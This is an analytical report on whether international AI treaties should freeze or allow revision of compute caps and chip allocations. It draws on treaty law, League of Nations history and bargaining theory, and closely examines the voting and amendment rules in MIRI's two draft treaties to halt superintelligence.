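# Freezing versus revising agreed arrangements in international AI treaties

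## What it means to freeze or revise a treaty's terms

An international AI treaty would be a written agreement in which states accept limits on how they build or use artificial intelligence. No treaty limiting frontier AI (the most advanced systems) is in force. Most drafts and proposals would limit compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models, which comes largely from specialised chips. A treaty might cap the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) that anyone may use to train one model, or allot each state a quantity of chips. Such rules would be meant to improve safety, but they also help to determine which states stay ahead in AI.

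Even a cap that is identical for everyone has this effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that US models are currently about seven months ahead of China's. When a cap takes effect, the leading state already has its best models and the people who built them, while the trailing state loses the most obvious way to catch up, a bigger training run. The trailing state could still gain ground through better algorithms and data, which, as Finke also notes, continue to improve models under a cap. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger. Allotting chips in proportion to current holdings has a clearer result, because it writes today's ranking into the treaty.

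States negotiating such rules therefore have to decide both where to set the limit and whether to guarantee the resulting positions or provide ways to change them. Diplomats and lawyers argued about the second question long before computers existed.

### A number, a position and a voting rule

"Keeping things as they are" can mean protecting a number in the treaty, a state's relative position, or the voting rule for changing either of them. A treaty can protect one of these without protecting the others.

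Freezing a number in a treaty does not necessarily freeze its effects. Suppose a treaty permanently fixes the amount of compute allowed in a training run. If researchers later learn to get the same result with half the compute, a run at the cap will achieve what previously took a run twice that size, so the limit becomes looser in practice. The gap between states may also close, since a state that is behind can scale up to the cap while the leader cannot go beyond it.

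Freezing a relative position instead fixes the ratio between states' holdings and lets the amounts change. A rule that one state may hold three chips for every two held by another lets both stockpiles double or triple, as long as the ratio stays the same.

The voting rule determines who must agree before the number or the ratio can change. If all parties must agree, each has a veto, including the one with the most to lose from the change. The same cap and unanimity rule can favour opposite sides, depending on what happens when the parties don't agree. If the cap continues until all parties vote to raise it, a single cautious state can keep it in place, but if it lapses unless all parties vote to renew it, a single impatient state can end it.

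The voting rule also matters for entrenchment, the process by which the parties an arrangement favours gain the power to keep it in place. A treaty that leaves one state ahead may help that state grow richer or better armed, and the state can use some of that advantage to defend the terms. Finke raises a version of this worry for AI, that someone might devote resources to keeping an agreement in force even after safe and beneficial development had become possible.

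### The tools, from firmest to loosest

A status quo guarantee is a term that protects the existing distribution of rights, shares or limits from change. A revision clause is any term that provides a way to change what the parties agreed. Revision clauses vary widely in how much change they bring about. The table below ranks these tools from most to least protective of existing terms.

| Tool | What it takes to change the terms | Where it leaves a state that likes the old terms |
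|---|---|---|
| Status quo guarantee | The parties must first give up their promise to protect those terms | Safe, with a claim on the others' support |
| Amendment by all | Every party accepts a new text | Able to block the change alone |
| Amendment by majority | A set share of the parties accepts a new text | Usually still under the old text; in some treaties it must accept or leave |
| Adjustment | The parties change a number or a list by a simpler procedure | Often under the new number even if it voted against |
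| Review conference | The parties meet on a schedule to assess the treaty | Unaffected, unless the conference also has power to change something |
| Expiry date | Nothing; the terms end unless the parties renew them | Obliged to win a renewal |
| Withdrawal clause | One party gives notice and goes | Unable to stop the departure |

The order is rough, and review conferences are hard to place in it. A review conference with no power to alter the text protects existing terms about as well as having no clause at all, even though it looks like a tool of revision and can occupy delegates for weeks. An expiry date may seem an administrative detail, but it shifts the whole burden of persuasion from the states that want change to the states that don't.

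Withdrawal belongs on the list even though it changes no terms, because a credible threat to leave is often what persuades the other parties to renegotiate terms they would rather keep.

### What happens when the treaty is silent

If a treaty's drafters forget to choose a tool for freezing or revising its terms, or can't agree on one, general international law supplies default rules. Most of these are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1969 and which entered into force in 1980. China is a party. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though American governments have long treated much of it as binding customary law.

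Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties may amend a treaty by agreement between them. For treaties with many parties, Article 40 requires whoever proposes an amendment to notify all the others, who each have a right to take part in the negotiation. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Between a state that accepts and a state that refuses, the old text continues to apply.

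Under this default, a willing group of parties can tighten a compute cap for itself, but loosening the cap requires everyone's agreement. If eight of ten parties under a cap of 100 units want to lower it to 50, they can do so among themselves, but the two that refuse may carry on at 100, which gives them an advantage over the rest. If the eight instead want to raise the cap to 200, they still owe the two holdouts the old limit of 100. Any training run above 100 would breach that obligation, because a run can't be above the limit for some states and below it for others.

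Article 41 supports the same conclusion. It lets some parties modify a treaty between themselves, provided that the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties keep their rights and carry no extra burden, and the change is compatible with carrying out the treaty's purpose as a whole. An agreement between two states to exempt each other from a safety cap would surely fail that test.

Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to withdraw, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no provision for ending or withdrawal, Article 56 presumes that parties may not leave unless they evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. In those cases, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice, though Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement.

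Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a reason to end or leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely case for an AI treaty is that a state outside it gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the states inside it.

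This plea looks weak for AI. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that new environmental knowledge, among other things, had released it from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a system of locks on the Danube. The court found that advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses through which the parties could take account of them. Anyone drafting an AI treaty expects AI to advance, since that is the reason for having the treaty. A government that later pleads surprise at the pace will have to explain the warnings in the treaty's preamble. Parties that want an exit for changed circumstances would do better to write one into the treaty.

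### The League of Nations tried to do both

The founding document of the League of Nations, the international body that the victors of the First World War set up in 1919, contained both a guarantee and a revision clause. Under Article 10 of UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919), members undertook to respect each other's territory and political independence and to protect them against external aggression. Article 19 allowed the Assembly, where every member had one vote, to "from time to time advise the reconsideration" of treaties that had become inapplicable. The Assembly could also advise members to consider conditions that might endanger peace.

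The clauses were badly matched because Article 10 bound every member, while Article 19 gave the Assembly a power to advise, and under Article 5 most Assembly decisions needed the agreement of every member present. Article 8 of the Covenant had a firmer revision clause, under which any plans for limiting armaments had to come up for reconsideration and revision at least every ten years. No general plan of that kind ever took effect, so the ten-year rule was never tested.

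*Abolition of China's Unequal Treaties and the Search for Regional Stability* (Ku, 1994) counts only two attempts to use Article 19 that ever reached the League. Bolivia and Peru made the first. Bolivia had lost more than 400 kilometres of coast, all it had, in a war that began in 1879, and in a 1904 peace treaty it recognised the territory as Chile's "absolutely and in perpetuity". *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* (International Court of Justice, 2018) recounts that on 1 November 1920 Bolivia asked the League to revise that treaty. Peru made a parallel request about its own treaty with Chile.

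Chile argued that both sides had carried out the treaty, so it could hardly be inapplicable, according to a September 1921 press cable preserved in Papers Past's *League and Treaties*. On this reading, the clause would never apply to an unequal treaty that worked as intended, which is the kind that a dissatisfied state most wants to reopen. A commission of jurists then found Bolivia's request inadmissible on a different ground, that only the states that had made a treaty could modify it, not the Assembly. Bolivia withdrew the request on 28 September 1921 and reserved the right to try again. Chile's delegate replied that his country would always oppose putting such a request on the agenda.

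Chile offered to talk but refused to change the treaty's text, and in 1923, when it proposed a new pact "without modifying the Peace Treaty", Bolivia broke off the discussion. In 1929 Chile and Peru divided two disputed provinces between them and promised that neither would cede any part of that land to a third state without the other's agreement. This gave Peru a veto that had not existed when Bolivia first complained. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018) shows how the veto helped to block the most promising negotiation in half a century. In the 1970s Chile was prepared to discuss a strip of territory for Bolivia, in exchange for land elsewhere, but had to ask Peru, which answered with a counter-proposal that neither Chile nor Bolivia would accept. When Bolivia later sued, the judges held that Chile had never bound itself to negotiate sovereign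 access to the sea, and observed that a duty to negotiate does not in general include a duty to agree.

China made the second attempt. Since 1842 foreign powers had held privileges there under what Chinese nationalists came to call the unequal treaties. Foreigners answered to their own consuls rather than to Chinese courts, and China could not set its own tariffs. According to Ku, these terms were unusually hard to change because each power had a most favoured nation clause, which entitled it to whatever any other power received. China therefore could not rearrange its relations with one power without involving all the rest. It had granted these clauses freely in the 1840s because treating all foreigners alike seemed only logical, and no one had planned for them to entrench the treaties.

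In 1925 the Chinese delegation put a draft resolution before the League of Nations Assembly that referred to "the applicability of Article 19" to China's situation. Redrafting removed the reference to the article before the text came up for adoption, leaving only a phrase about the spirit of the Covenant. China tried again in 1929, asking only for a committee to study how the article might work, but did not get one. In its motion, China pointed out that the Assembly had "not once" acted on the article in ten years. By then the appeal had become something of a ritual, and the delegate whose account appears in the New Zealand Government's *The League of Nations* (1930) wrote that his Chinese colleague had made "the usual reference" to Article 19.

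The clause had no effect partly because the Assembly needed unanimity even to give advice, so the states that profited from a treaty, or their allies, could block it. Ku's account puts at least as much weight on members' fear for other treaties. The Chinese delegate, C. C. Wu, said in committee that some members worried that reconsidering China's treaties might also unsettle others on which the balance of the world depended. German support added to this fear, because everyone knew Germany wanted to revise the Treaty of Versailles. Because the clause applied to treaties in general, members had to judge each request as a precedent for every border in Europe, a problem that a narrow clause would have avoided.

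The League's members were able to change other terms, but these concerned housekeeping rather than security. The annotations in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* record amendments on sharing out the budget, judicial settlement of disputes and electing temporary members of the Council, all in force by 1926. Amendments to the article on sanctions, which the Assembly adopted in 1921, never got the ratifications they needed.

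China eventually got its revision by other means, as its influence grew. The United States and Britain gave up their privileges in new treaties in January 1943, when they needed China as an ally in the war against Japan, and the remaining powers had done the same by 1947. Ku gives much of the credit to the Nationalist government, which had unified the country in 1928 and made it a state that others had to deal with.

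### Carr's criticism, and the answer from weak states

The best-known critic of the League's approach was E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat who wrote *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). Its chapter on treaty revision, reissued in *Peaceful Change* as Carr (2016), begins with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of changing cannot preserve itself, which Carr applied to relations between states. In his view, the victors of 1918 treated the settlement as law and its defence as morality, although it also reflected who had been strong that year. He argued that respect for treaties would last only if there was an effective political way to change them.

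He did not think a better Article 19 would have supplied it. Parliaments can change people's rights against their will because a government stands behind them, and no such government exists between states. His model was industrial bargaining. Employers had once resisted every demand and workers had struck, but over time the two sides learned to negotiate because each knew what the other could do. The possibility of a strike made the talks serious. Peaceful change between states would likewise have to take account of power as well as justice.

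Carr's example badly damaged his argument. The first edition described the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia, as the nearest thing in recent years to a major settlement by peaceful change. Czechoslovakia took no part in the negotiations, and six months later German troops occupied Prague. Carr cut the passage from the 1946 edition.

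The main argument for guaranteeing a treaty's terms is that weak states depend on them. A strong state can usually look after its interests whatever a treaty contains, but a weak state has little except the text and other states' promises to uphold it. A procedure that adjusts terms to match power will tend to do so at the weak state's expense. China's history supports both revision and guarantees. China suffered for decades from treaties that nobody would reopen, and it also suffered when Japan, dissatisfied with the same set of arrangements, invaded Manchuria in 1931 and other states did nothing effective to preserve China's territory.

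Munich does not discredit every kind of revision, and the interwar debate extended well beyond Carr. Kristensen (2019), in *'Peaceful change' in International Relations*, recovers arguments for legal and institutional methods of change as well as for political bargaining, and treats the link with appeasement as a problem throughout the discussion. The faults at Munich were that other states negotiated the change under a threat of war and that Czechoslovakia, which lost territory, had no say. Requiring the consent of whoever stands to lose would have protected Czechoslovakia, but it would also have given Chile the same veto that it used against Bolivia.

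### Bargaining when power shifts

Political scientists have since stated Carr's problem more precisely. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) and Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) examine why states fight when fighting is costly and a bargain could leave both sides better off. One of their explanations, shifting power, applies to leaving a treaty as well as to going to war.

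Suppose states A and B share a benefit worth 100, and a treaty gives A 80 and B 20. If the treaty collapsed, they would compete for the benefit and split it in proportion to their strength, but each would lose 10 in the struggle. As long as A has four times B's strength, collapse would leave A with 70 and B with 10, so both prefer the treaty.

Now B catches up until the two are equally strong. Collapse would give each of them 50 minus a loss of 10, or 40. B receives only 20 under the treaty, so it has a reason to leave until its share reaches 40. A also has a reason to concede, because it would keep 60 under a 60-40 split but get only 40 if B left. A frozen treaty would therefore collapse, even though both sides would do better under several revised ones.

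The result in this example depends heavily on how much B loses by leaving. If that loss were 30 instead of 10, collapse would give B only 20, the same as the treaty, and the old terms would survive B's rise unchanged. A guarantee can therefore hold through a large change in power if the loss from leaving is large enough. This is a concern for AI treaties because Finke assumes, as the pessimistic case, that great powers would have little to lose from breaking an agreement except their reputations.

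A may still refuse to concede because it has to consider the next demand too. Suppose the two sides must divide the same benefit today and tomorrow, and a collapse today would settle the shares for both days, again leaving each side 10 a day worse off. If A breaks the treaty now, while it has its advantage, it gets 70 a day, or 140 in total. If A stays, it can hold out for as much as the whole 100 today. B would accept that because it can insist on 40 tomorrow, when the two sides are equal, whereas leaving today would bring it only 10 a day, or 20 in total. A can then keep 60 tomorrow, which brings its total to 160, so it stays.

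But suppose A expects B to overtake it, so that tomorrow B has four times A's strength. B will then insist on 70, and A can keep at most 30. Staying is now worth at most 130 to A, while breaking the treaty at once is worth 140, so A does better by breaking it, even though this wastes 20 a day. B would gladly promise to take only 50 tomorrow, which would satisfy A and still leave B far better off than a collapse. But B will be able to get 70 tomorrow by leaving, and A knows it. Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer such a bargain, but there is no way to make the stronger party keep to it later.

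With these numbers, A breaks the treaty only if it expects its share of the two states' combined strength to fall by more than 50 percentage points, from 80 per cent to below 30, from one day to the next. The treaty can survive a slow decline, but not a sudden shift that is large compared with the losses from the treaty's collapse. Many people working on AI expect such a shift if one state gets well ahead.

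AI adds a complication, which Fearon examined in a later paper on bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. Conceding chips, unlike conceding money, gives B more of what decides who is stronger at the next review, so B's next demand is more likely to succeed. A revision clause can reduce A's fear by limiting how far shares may move at one time, or by tying them to a formula, but it can't remove the fear, because B may become strong enough to disregard those limits too.

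### The best case for freezing and the best case for revising

If states know that shares will follow power at the next review, each has a reason to build up its power beforehand. In the example, B earned its 40 by becoming strong enough to walk out. Under an AI treaty, the states most entitled to a larger share of compute would be those that had pushed hardest against the limits, for instance by building chip factories and data centres in readiness for a rule change. Finke sees a similar danger in a fixed expiry date, because developers could spend the intervening years preparing for it and anyone with a stake in the outcome would have a date to lobby towards. A guarantee against revision removes this incentive. It also makes it safer for a weak state to give something up, because nobody will close down a programme in exchange for terms that a stronger neighbour can reopen in five years.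 And if the limit exists to prevent an irreversible disaster, wrongly loosening it is worse than wrongly waiting.

Much of the case for revising also rests on safety. A frozen cap in FLOP gets weaker every time algorithms improve, so parties that want the same protection in five years will have to lower it. A treaty that makes every change difficult also makes it difficult to lower the cap.

Freezing a treaty's terms also gives a state that expects to rise little reason to sign, since it would be accepting permanent second place. If it does sign, it will leave at the point shown in the worked example. The cautious states would then have lost the whole limit by defending their exact shares of it. Finke expects governments' views of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than their views in most other fields, which makes it more likely that some party will come to find the original terms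 intolerable.

Much of the disagreement is about what would prompt a revision. Changing a cap in response to new evidence about danger doesn't reward any state for building up power, but changing the shares because a rival can now threaten to leave does. A treaty's text could allow the first kind of change and forbid the second, but the same governments would vote on both, and a state that wanted more chips would have a strong incentive to present its demand as a finding about safety.

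## The draft agreement to halt superintelligence and who may change it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has written the most detailed draft of an AI treaty. Its staff think superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. They want governments to ban it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

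MIRI has published two main versions of the agreement, which differ greatly in who may change the rules. The first, the website draft, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of Congress had asked which legislative proposals would help. The second, the November draft, dates from 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) and the conference version of the paper (July 2026) keep the November draft's council of two states.

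Both drafts are sketches, and no government has adopted either. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and many of its numbers as guesses, so some of its odder clauses may be unintentional.

### Limits on training and chips

Both versions sort training runs by size. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it. Between 10^22 and 10^24, *Article IV* of the website draft requires developers to report the run in advance, submit their code and let inspectors see their data. An international agency can pause the run if the model looks worrying. Above 10^24, training is illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without it, developers could take a powerful model from before the treaty and keep improving it.

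Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Around 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. MIRI set the cap below all of these because nobody knows what size of training run would produce a dangerous model, and because a cap that is too high could be fatal, which is worse than the expense of one that is too low.

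The chip rules exist to make the training rules enforceable. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state must move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into sites that inspectors can monitor. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own roughly that many. Smaller clusters can stay where they are, as long as nobody links them together or uses them for banned training.

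MIRI's cap favours the leading state more than a higher cap would, because it sits below models that both the United States and China already have. Those models may keep running, but nobody may train a new one on the same scale. Under Article XIII of the website draft, a party also gets no access to another party's models unless the owner grants it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks. The United States would give up the chance to extend that lead, but it would keep its existing models, and China would lose the most direct way of matching them. The draft contains no clause about ranking, but it makes the existing ranking hard to change while the limits hold.

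### How a fixed cap gets looser

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a fixed cap loosens. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms have historically improved threefold a year, so each year a developer needs only a third as many operations to reach a given level of capability.

To hold capability constant at that rate, the parties would have to divide the cap by three every year. After *t* years the cap would be 10^24 / 3^t, which is about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. It would fall below 10^22 after log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2, years.

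| Years after signing | Cap that would hold capability constant (FLOP) | What a run at an unchanged 10^24 cap is worth, in signing-day FLOP | Time 16 H100s need to match a signing-day run of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 9 days |
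| 4.2 | 10^22 | 10^26 | 1 week |

The last column assumes that the chips use low-precision arithmetic and run at half their peak speed. It shows why the drift is a problem for inspectors as well as for the cap. On signing day, someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach the banned level, which is long enough to deter most people. Four years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in nine days, in a run close to the size that doesn't have to be reported.

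The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same pace, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would reach the level of an ordinary home computer after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and do not think they should.

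The drift also occurs before a treaty is signed. More than a year has passed since MIRI published the November draft, so if the rate has held, a treaty signed today with the same numerical limit would allow roughly three times as much as MIRI intended.

The factor of three is uncertain. "Algorithmic progress in language models" (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), the source of the figure, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If it halves every five months, the compute needed would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in under three years. If it halves every fourteen months, the same drop would take nearly eight years.

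Newer estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that it was improving about fourfold a year, which would use up the hundredfold gap between MIRI's two thresholds in 3.3 years instead of 4.2. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025), found that most of the gain they could explain since 2012 came from innovations that help large training runs more than small ones, and that small models had improved much more slowly. If they are right, efficiency would improve more slowly for runs of the size that MIRI leaves unmonitored. A treaty that stopped runs from growing would also remove some of the gain. A drafter could reasonably plan for anything from a doubling to a fivefold improvement each year, and even a doubling would use up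 the gap in under seven years.

### The research ban as a brake

MIRI would rather prevent the drift than keep adjusting to it, so both drafts restrict research on more efficient AI training, better AI chips, better ways of making those chips, and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. A division of the international agency decides which of this research to ban outright and which to allow under supervision.

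The website draft covers any improvement to frontier training methods that raises capability or efficiency, and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The November draft covers methods that would "significantly" increase capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute required, and it expressly permits work on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and other specific applications.

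Each state would set up an agency to penalise forbidden research. Inspectors could interview researchers, place auditors inside high-risk organisations and track where former AI researchers now work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their version adds a list of approved techniques, and reported training runs may use only those. An unfamiliar method in the code would then be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

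The narrower wording could miss gradual progress, though. A threefold improvement in a year can come from twelve monthly improvements of about 10 per cent, and it would be hard to call any one of them dramatic. The website draft would cover all twelve, but it would also restrict a large part of ordinary machine learning. The list of approved techniques helps with runs that developers have to report, but nobody checks runs below 10^22.

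Even a ban that mostly works may not be enough for a halt lasting decades. If it slowed the yearly fall in the compute requirement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, the hundredfold gap would last about 11 years, and at a factor of 1.2 it would last about 25. Progress can also come in large jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Another discovery like that could come with little warning.

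The ban also assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, governments will need to control running models as well as training them, but their framework concentrates on training. The plan therefore becomes more fragile the longer governments wait to adopt it.

MIRI expects some AI progress despite the agreement. Under Article XIII in both drafts, the agency may test new models to find out whether the thresholds need to change, and if they do, someone has to change them.

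### Two sets of rules for changing the terms

The website draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all the parties, an Executive Council of fifteen states and a technical secretariat under a Director-General. The November draft keeps a Director-General and a technical staff, and places them under an Executive Council that starts with two members. It has no conference with voting powers.

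| | Website draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, plus ten states elected for two years | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Changing the FLOP thresholds or the definition of restricted research | The secretariat proposes; a majority of council members voting decides | The technical staff make the change; any council member can veto it |
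| Emergency changes | The Director-General acts alone for 30 days; a council majority must then approve | The Director-General acts alone for 30 days; every council member must then agree |
| Exempting a type of training from the ban | Two thirds of the council | The technical staff decide; any council member can veto |
| Proposing an amendment | Any party, but a third of the parties must support considering it | The council; other parties may only recommend |
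| Adopting an amendment | Every party accepts and none votes against; or the council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days | All council members agree |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

In this report's terms, the second row is an adjustment and the sixth is an amendment. The website draft has the looser rule for adjusting numbers and the much stricter rule for amending text.

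*Article XIV* of the draft agreement provides two ways to amend it, and any party can block either. On the ordinary route, all parties must accept the amendment, so a government that never replies holds it up for everyone. Such inertia helped defeat the League of Nations' amendments on sanctions. On the route through the council, a party can block a change only by objecting, because silence counts as consent after 90 days.

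The clauses closely resemble those of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention allows approval by silence only for technical and administrative changes, but MIRI's wording appears to allow it for amendments too. If MIRI meant to cover only technical changes, the clause would add little, because a council majority can already make most of them.

Under the website draft, the council needs a two-thirds majority to exempt, say, medical AI from the 10^24 cap, but only a simple majority to raise the cap for everybody. This difference is hard to explain except as an oversight.

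### Whether two states would act faster than fifteen

Scher and colleagues argue that keeping down the number of parties needed to modify the agreement makes it as responsive as possible. This is plainly right for amendments. Suppose a treaty has 190 parties and each has a 99 per cent chance of letting a given amendment through. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99^190, or about 15 per cent. With two parties it is 98 per cent. Real governments don't decide independently, but an amendment is still harder to pass when more parties must accept it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons and is MIRI's main model, has never been amended.

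It is much less clear that vetoes suit the thresholds, which will need changing far more often. The two governments with vetoes under the November draft can act quickly when they agree, but nothing in the draft forces a decision when they don't, and two rivals arguing over chips and inspections can take a very long time. Under Article III of the website draft, by contrast, the council first looks for consensus, and if it finds none after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough.

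One advantage of the November draft is that its technical staff can lower the cap on their own initiative, and the new cap stands unless Washington or Beijing vetoes it. Neither government has to ask for a cut publicly, which may matter to leaders who would rather let it happen than defend it. In the website draft, the Director-General proposes changes and the council has to approve them. A Director-General who dislikes a change could block it by not proposing it. Removing the Director-General takes two thirds of the council, so any six of the fifteen members could prevent it.

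Review conferences will not make up for a slow council, because under either draft they take place every three years and have no stated power to change anything. At the historical rate of progress, a fixed cap would become 27 times looser between conferences.

### Whether the rules resist pressure to relax

According to the commentary on the November draft, another reason to require consensus is that it makes the limits resilient to short-term pressure to loosen them. If an American president wants a higher cap and China's leaders do not, the cap stays where it is. The same veto also guards against another concern raised in the commentary, that overzealous officials might impose needless restrictions.

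But the protection works only against loosening by a vote. Suppose the research ban fails and efficiency keeps tripling every year. After the first year, the technical staff lower the cap to 3.3 × 10^23 to keep its effect the same, but the United States vetoes the cut. A run at the cap can now achieve what took three times as much compute when the treaty was signed. After two more annual vetoes, it can achieve what took 27 times as much. The United States now has a far looser treaty without anyone voting to relax it, and China, which wanted the cuts, had no way to stop this short of leaving.

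In the November draft, then, either power can block a formal change to tighten or loosen the cap. If the cap becomes less strict in practice while its number stays the same, this veto favors whichever power wants looser limits. The draft's argument holds if the research ban holds, but if the ban fails, a rule that makes the number hard to change will weaken the limit.

Emergency powers do little to change this. The Director-General can cut the cap at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the cut lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Neither draft specifies whether the Director-General could issue the same cut again on day 31. A better remedy would be to write the expected cuts into the treaty. The cap would then fall every year unless the council agreed to stop it, so a veto would protect the tighter limit.

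In the website draft, no single state can block a change to the cap. If all fifteen council members vote, eight can raise or lower it, even if all five permanent members are opposed. But this rule exposes the cap to vote-buying. The council copies the membership of the UN Security Council, including its ten seats for states elected to two-year terms. In "How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59 per cent while it held one of these Security Council seats, which they interpreted as vote-buying. A great power that wanted a looser cap would need to win over only a handful of temporary members, and could probably buy the votes of some of them.

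The United States and China would also probably not join a treaty that let eight other states set the limits on their AI industries. This seems to be a large part of why MIRI moved to a council of two. Scher and colleagues say the arrangement reflects geopolitical realities, and the November draft leaves much of the checking to the two powers' own intelligence agencies, whereas the website draft relied on a central inspectorate.

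Yet the council of two has its own weakness when both members want looser limits. The United States and China have the largest AI industries, so they have the most to gain from relaxing the limits. If both governments decided in a recession that a higher cap would help, they could raise it the same day. Under the website draft, they would need at least four other votes, and more if every member took part.

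### What a third state can do

Under the website draft, a state such as Brazil has real influence over the treaty's text. It can propose amendments, veto those of other states, vote in the annual conference and stand for one of the ten elected seats. It has much less influence over the FLOP thresholds, which it can change only by winning a seat and getting a majority to agree.

Under the November draft, Brazil can recommend an amendment, which the council must consider but need not adopt. Brazil can also attend the review conferences and send a representative to the division that defines restricted research, though the council can veto that division's decisions. Brazil cannot block anything, including amendments by the two powers. Those two could tighten or loosen the cap, rewrite the articles or exempt themselves, and their amendments would take effect as soon as both agreed.

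The Vienna Convention's default rule would have protected Brazil against a looser cap it had not accepted, but the November draft removes this protection. A state that joined because it feared superintelligence would have no legal way to stop the United States and China from lifting the limits.

Day-to-day decisions follow the same pattern. Suppose Brazil wants to train a model for its public services using 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the website draft, it reports the run to the agency and may go ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. MIRI's November draft requires approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. American and Chinese developers need the same two approvals, so each country can also block the other's runs. But because the rule names those two countries rather than the members of the council, Brazil would not get an inspector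 even if it had a council seat.

The November draft also requires the council's consensus before one party can sell another the equipment for making AI chips, and lets the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. MIRI's reason is that a state that built its own chip industry under the treaty and then withdrew would be far more dangerous than one that had only bought some chips. But a country without a chip industry would then need permission from two countries that have one, and those two can also decide whether it ever joins them on the council. This would be strong entrenchment, even if neither power had planned it.

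Withdrawal is not a real solution for a third state. Both drafts allow a party to withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those 12 months, it must hand over its chip clusters and chip-making equipment or put them permanently out of use. Afterwards it can still face sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

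In the bargaining example above, old terms could survive a large change in power if leaving were damaging enough, and MIRI's draft makes leaving very damaging. The threat is believable for Brazil, but it is harder to imagine anyone removing the chips from an American or Chinese data centre against the government's will. The commentary mentions stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. Without such measures, the withdrawal clause binds the United States and China, the two states that can change the treaty, much less tightly than it binds the others.

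The best defence of the November draft is that most third states now have no say in the race to superintelligence, and would be safer inside a treaty run by two powers than with no treaty. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join, partly because members could keep using AI chips while outsiders would struggle to buy any.

A few states could refuse to sign until they got a seat on the council. The Netherlands could do this because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea could try the same with the memory chips that AI hardware needs. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have a harder time getting a seat, since MIRI suggests that it follow the rules through a side arrangement without becoming a party. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow to include states with this kind of leverage. But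 each new member would add another veto, so one more government could block lowering the cap.

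## Proposals for when limits on AI training should be relaxed or end

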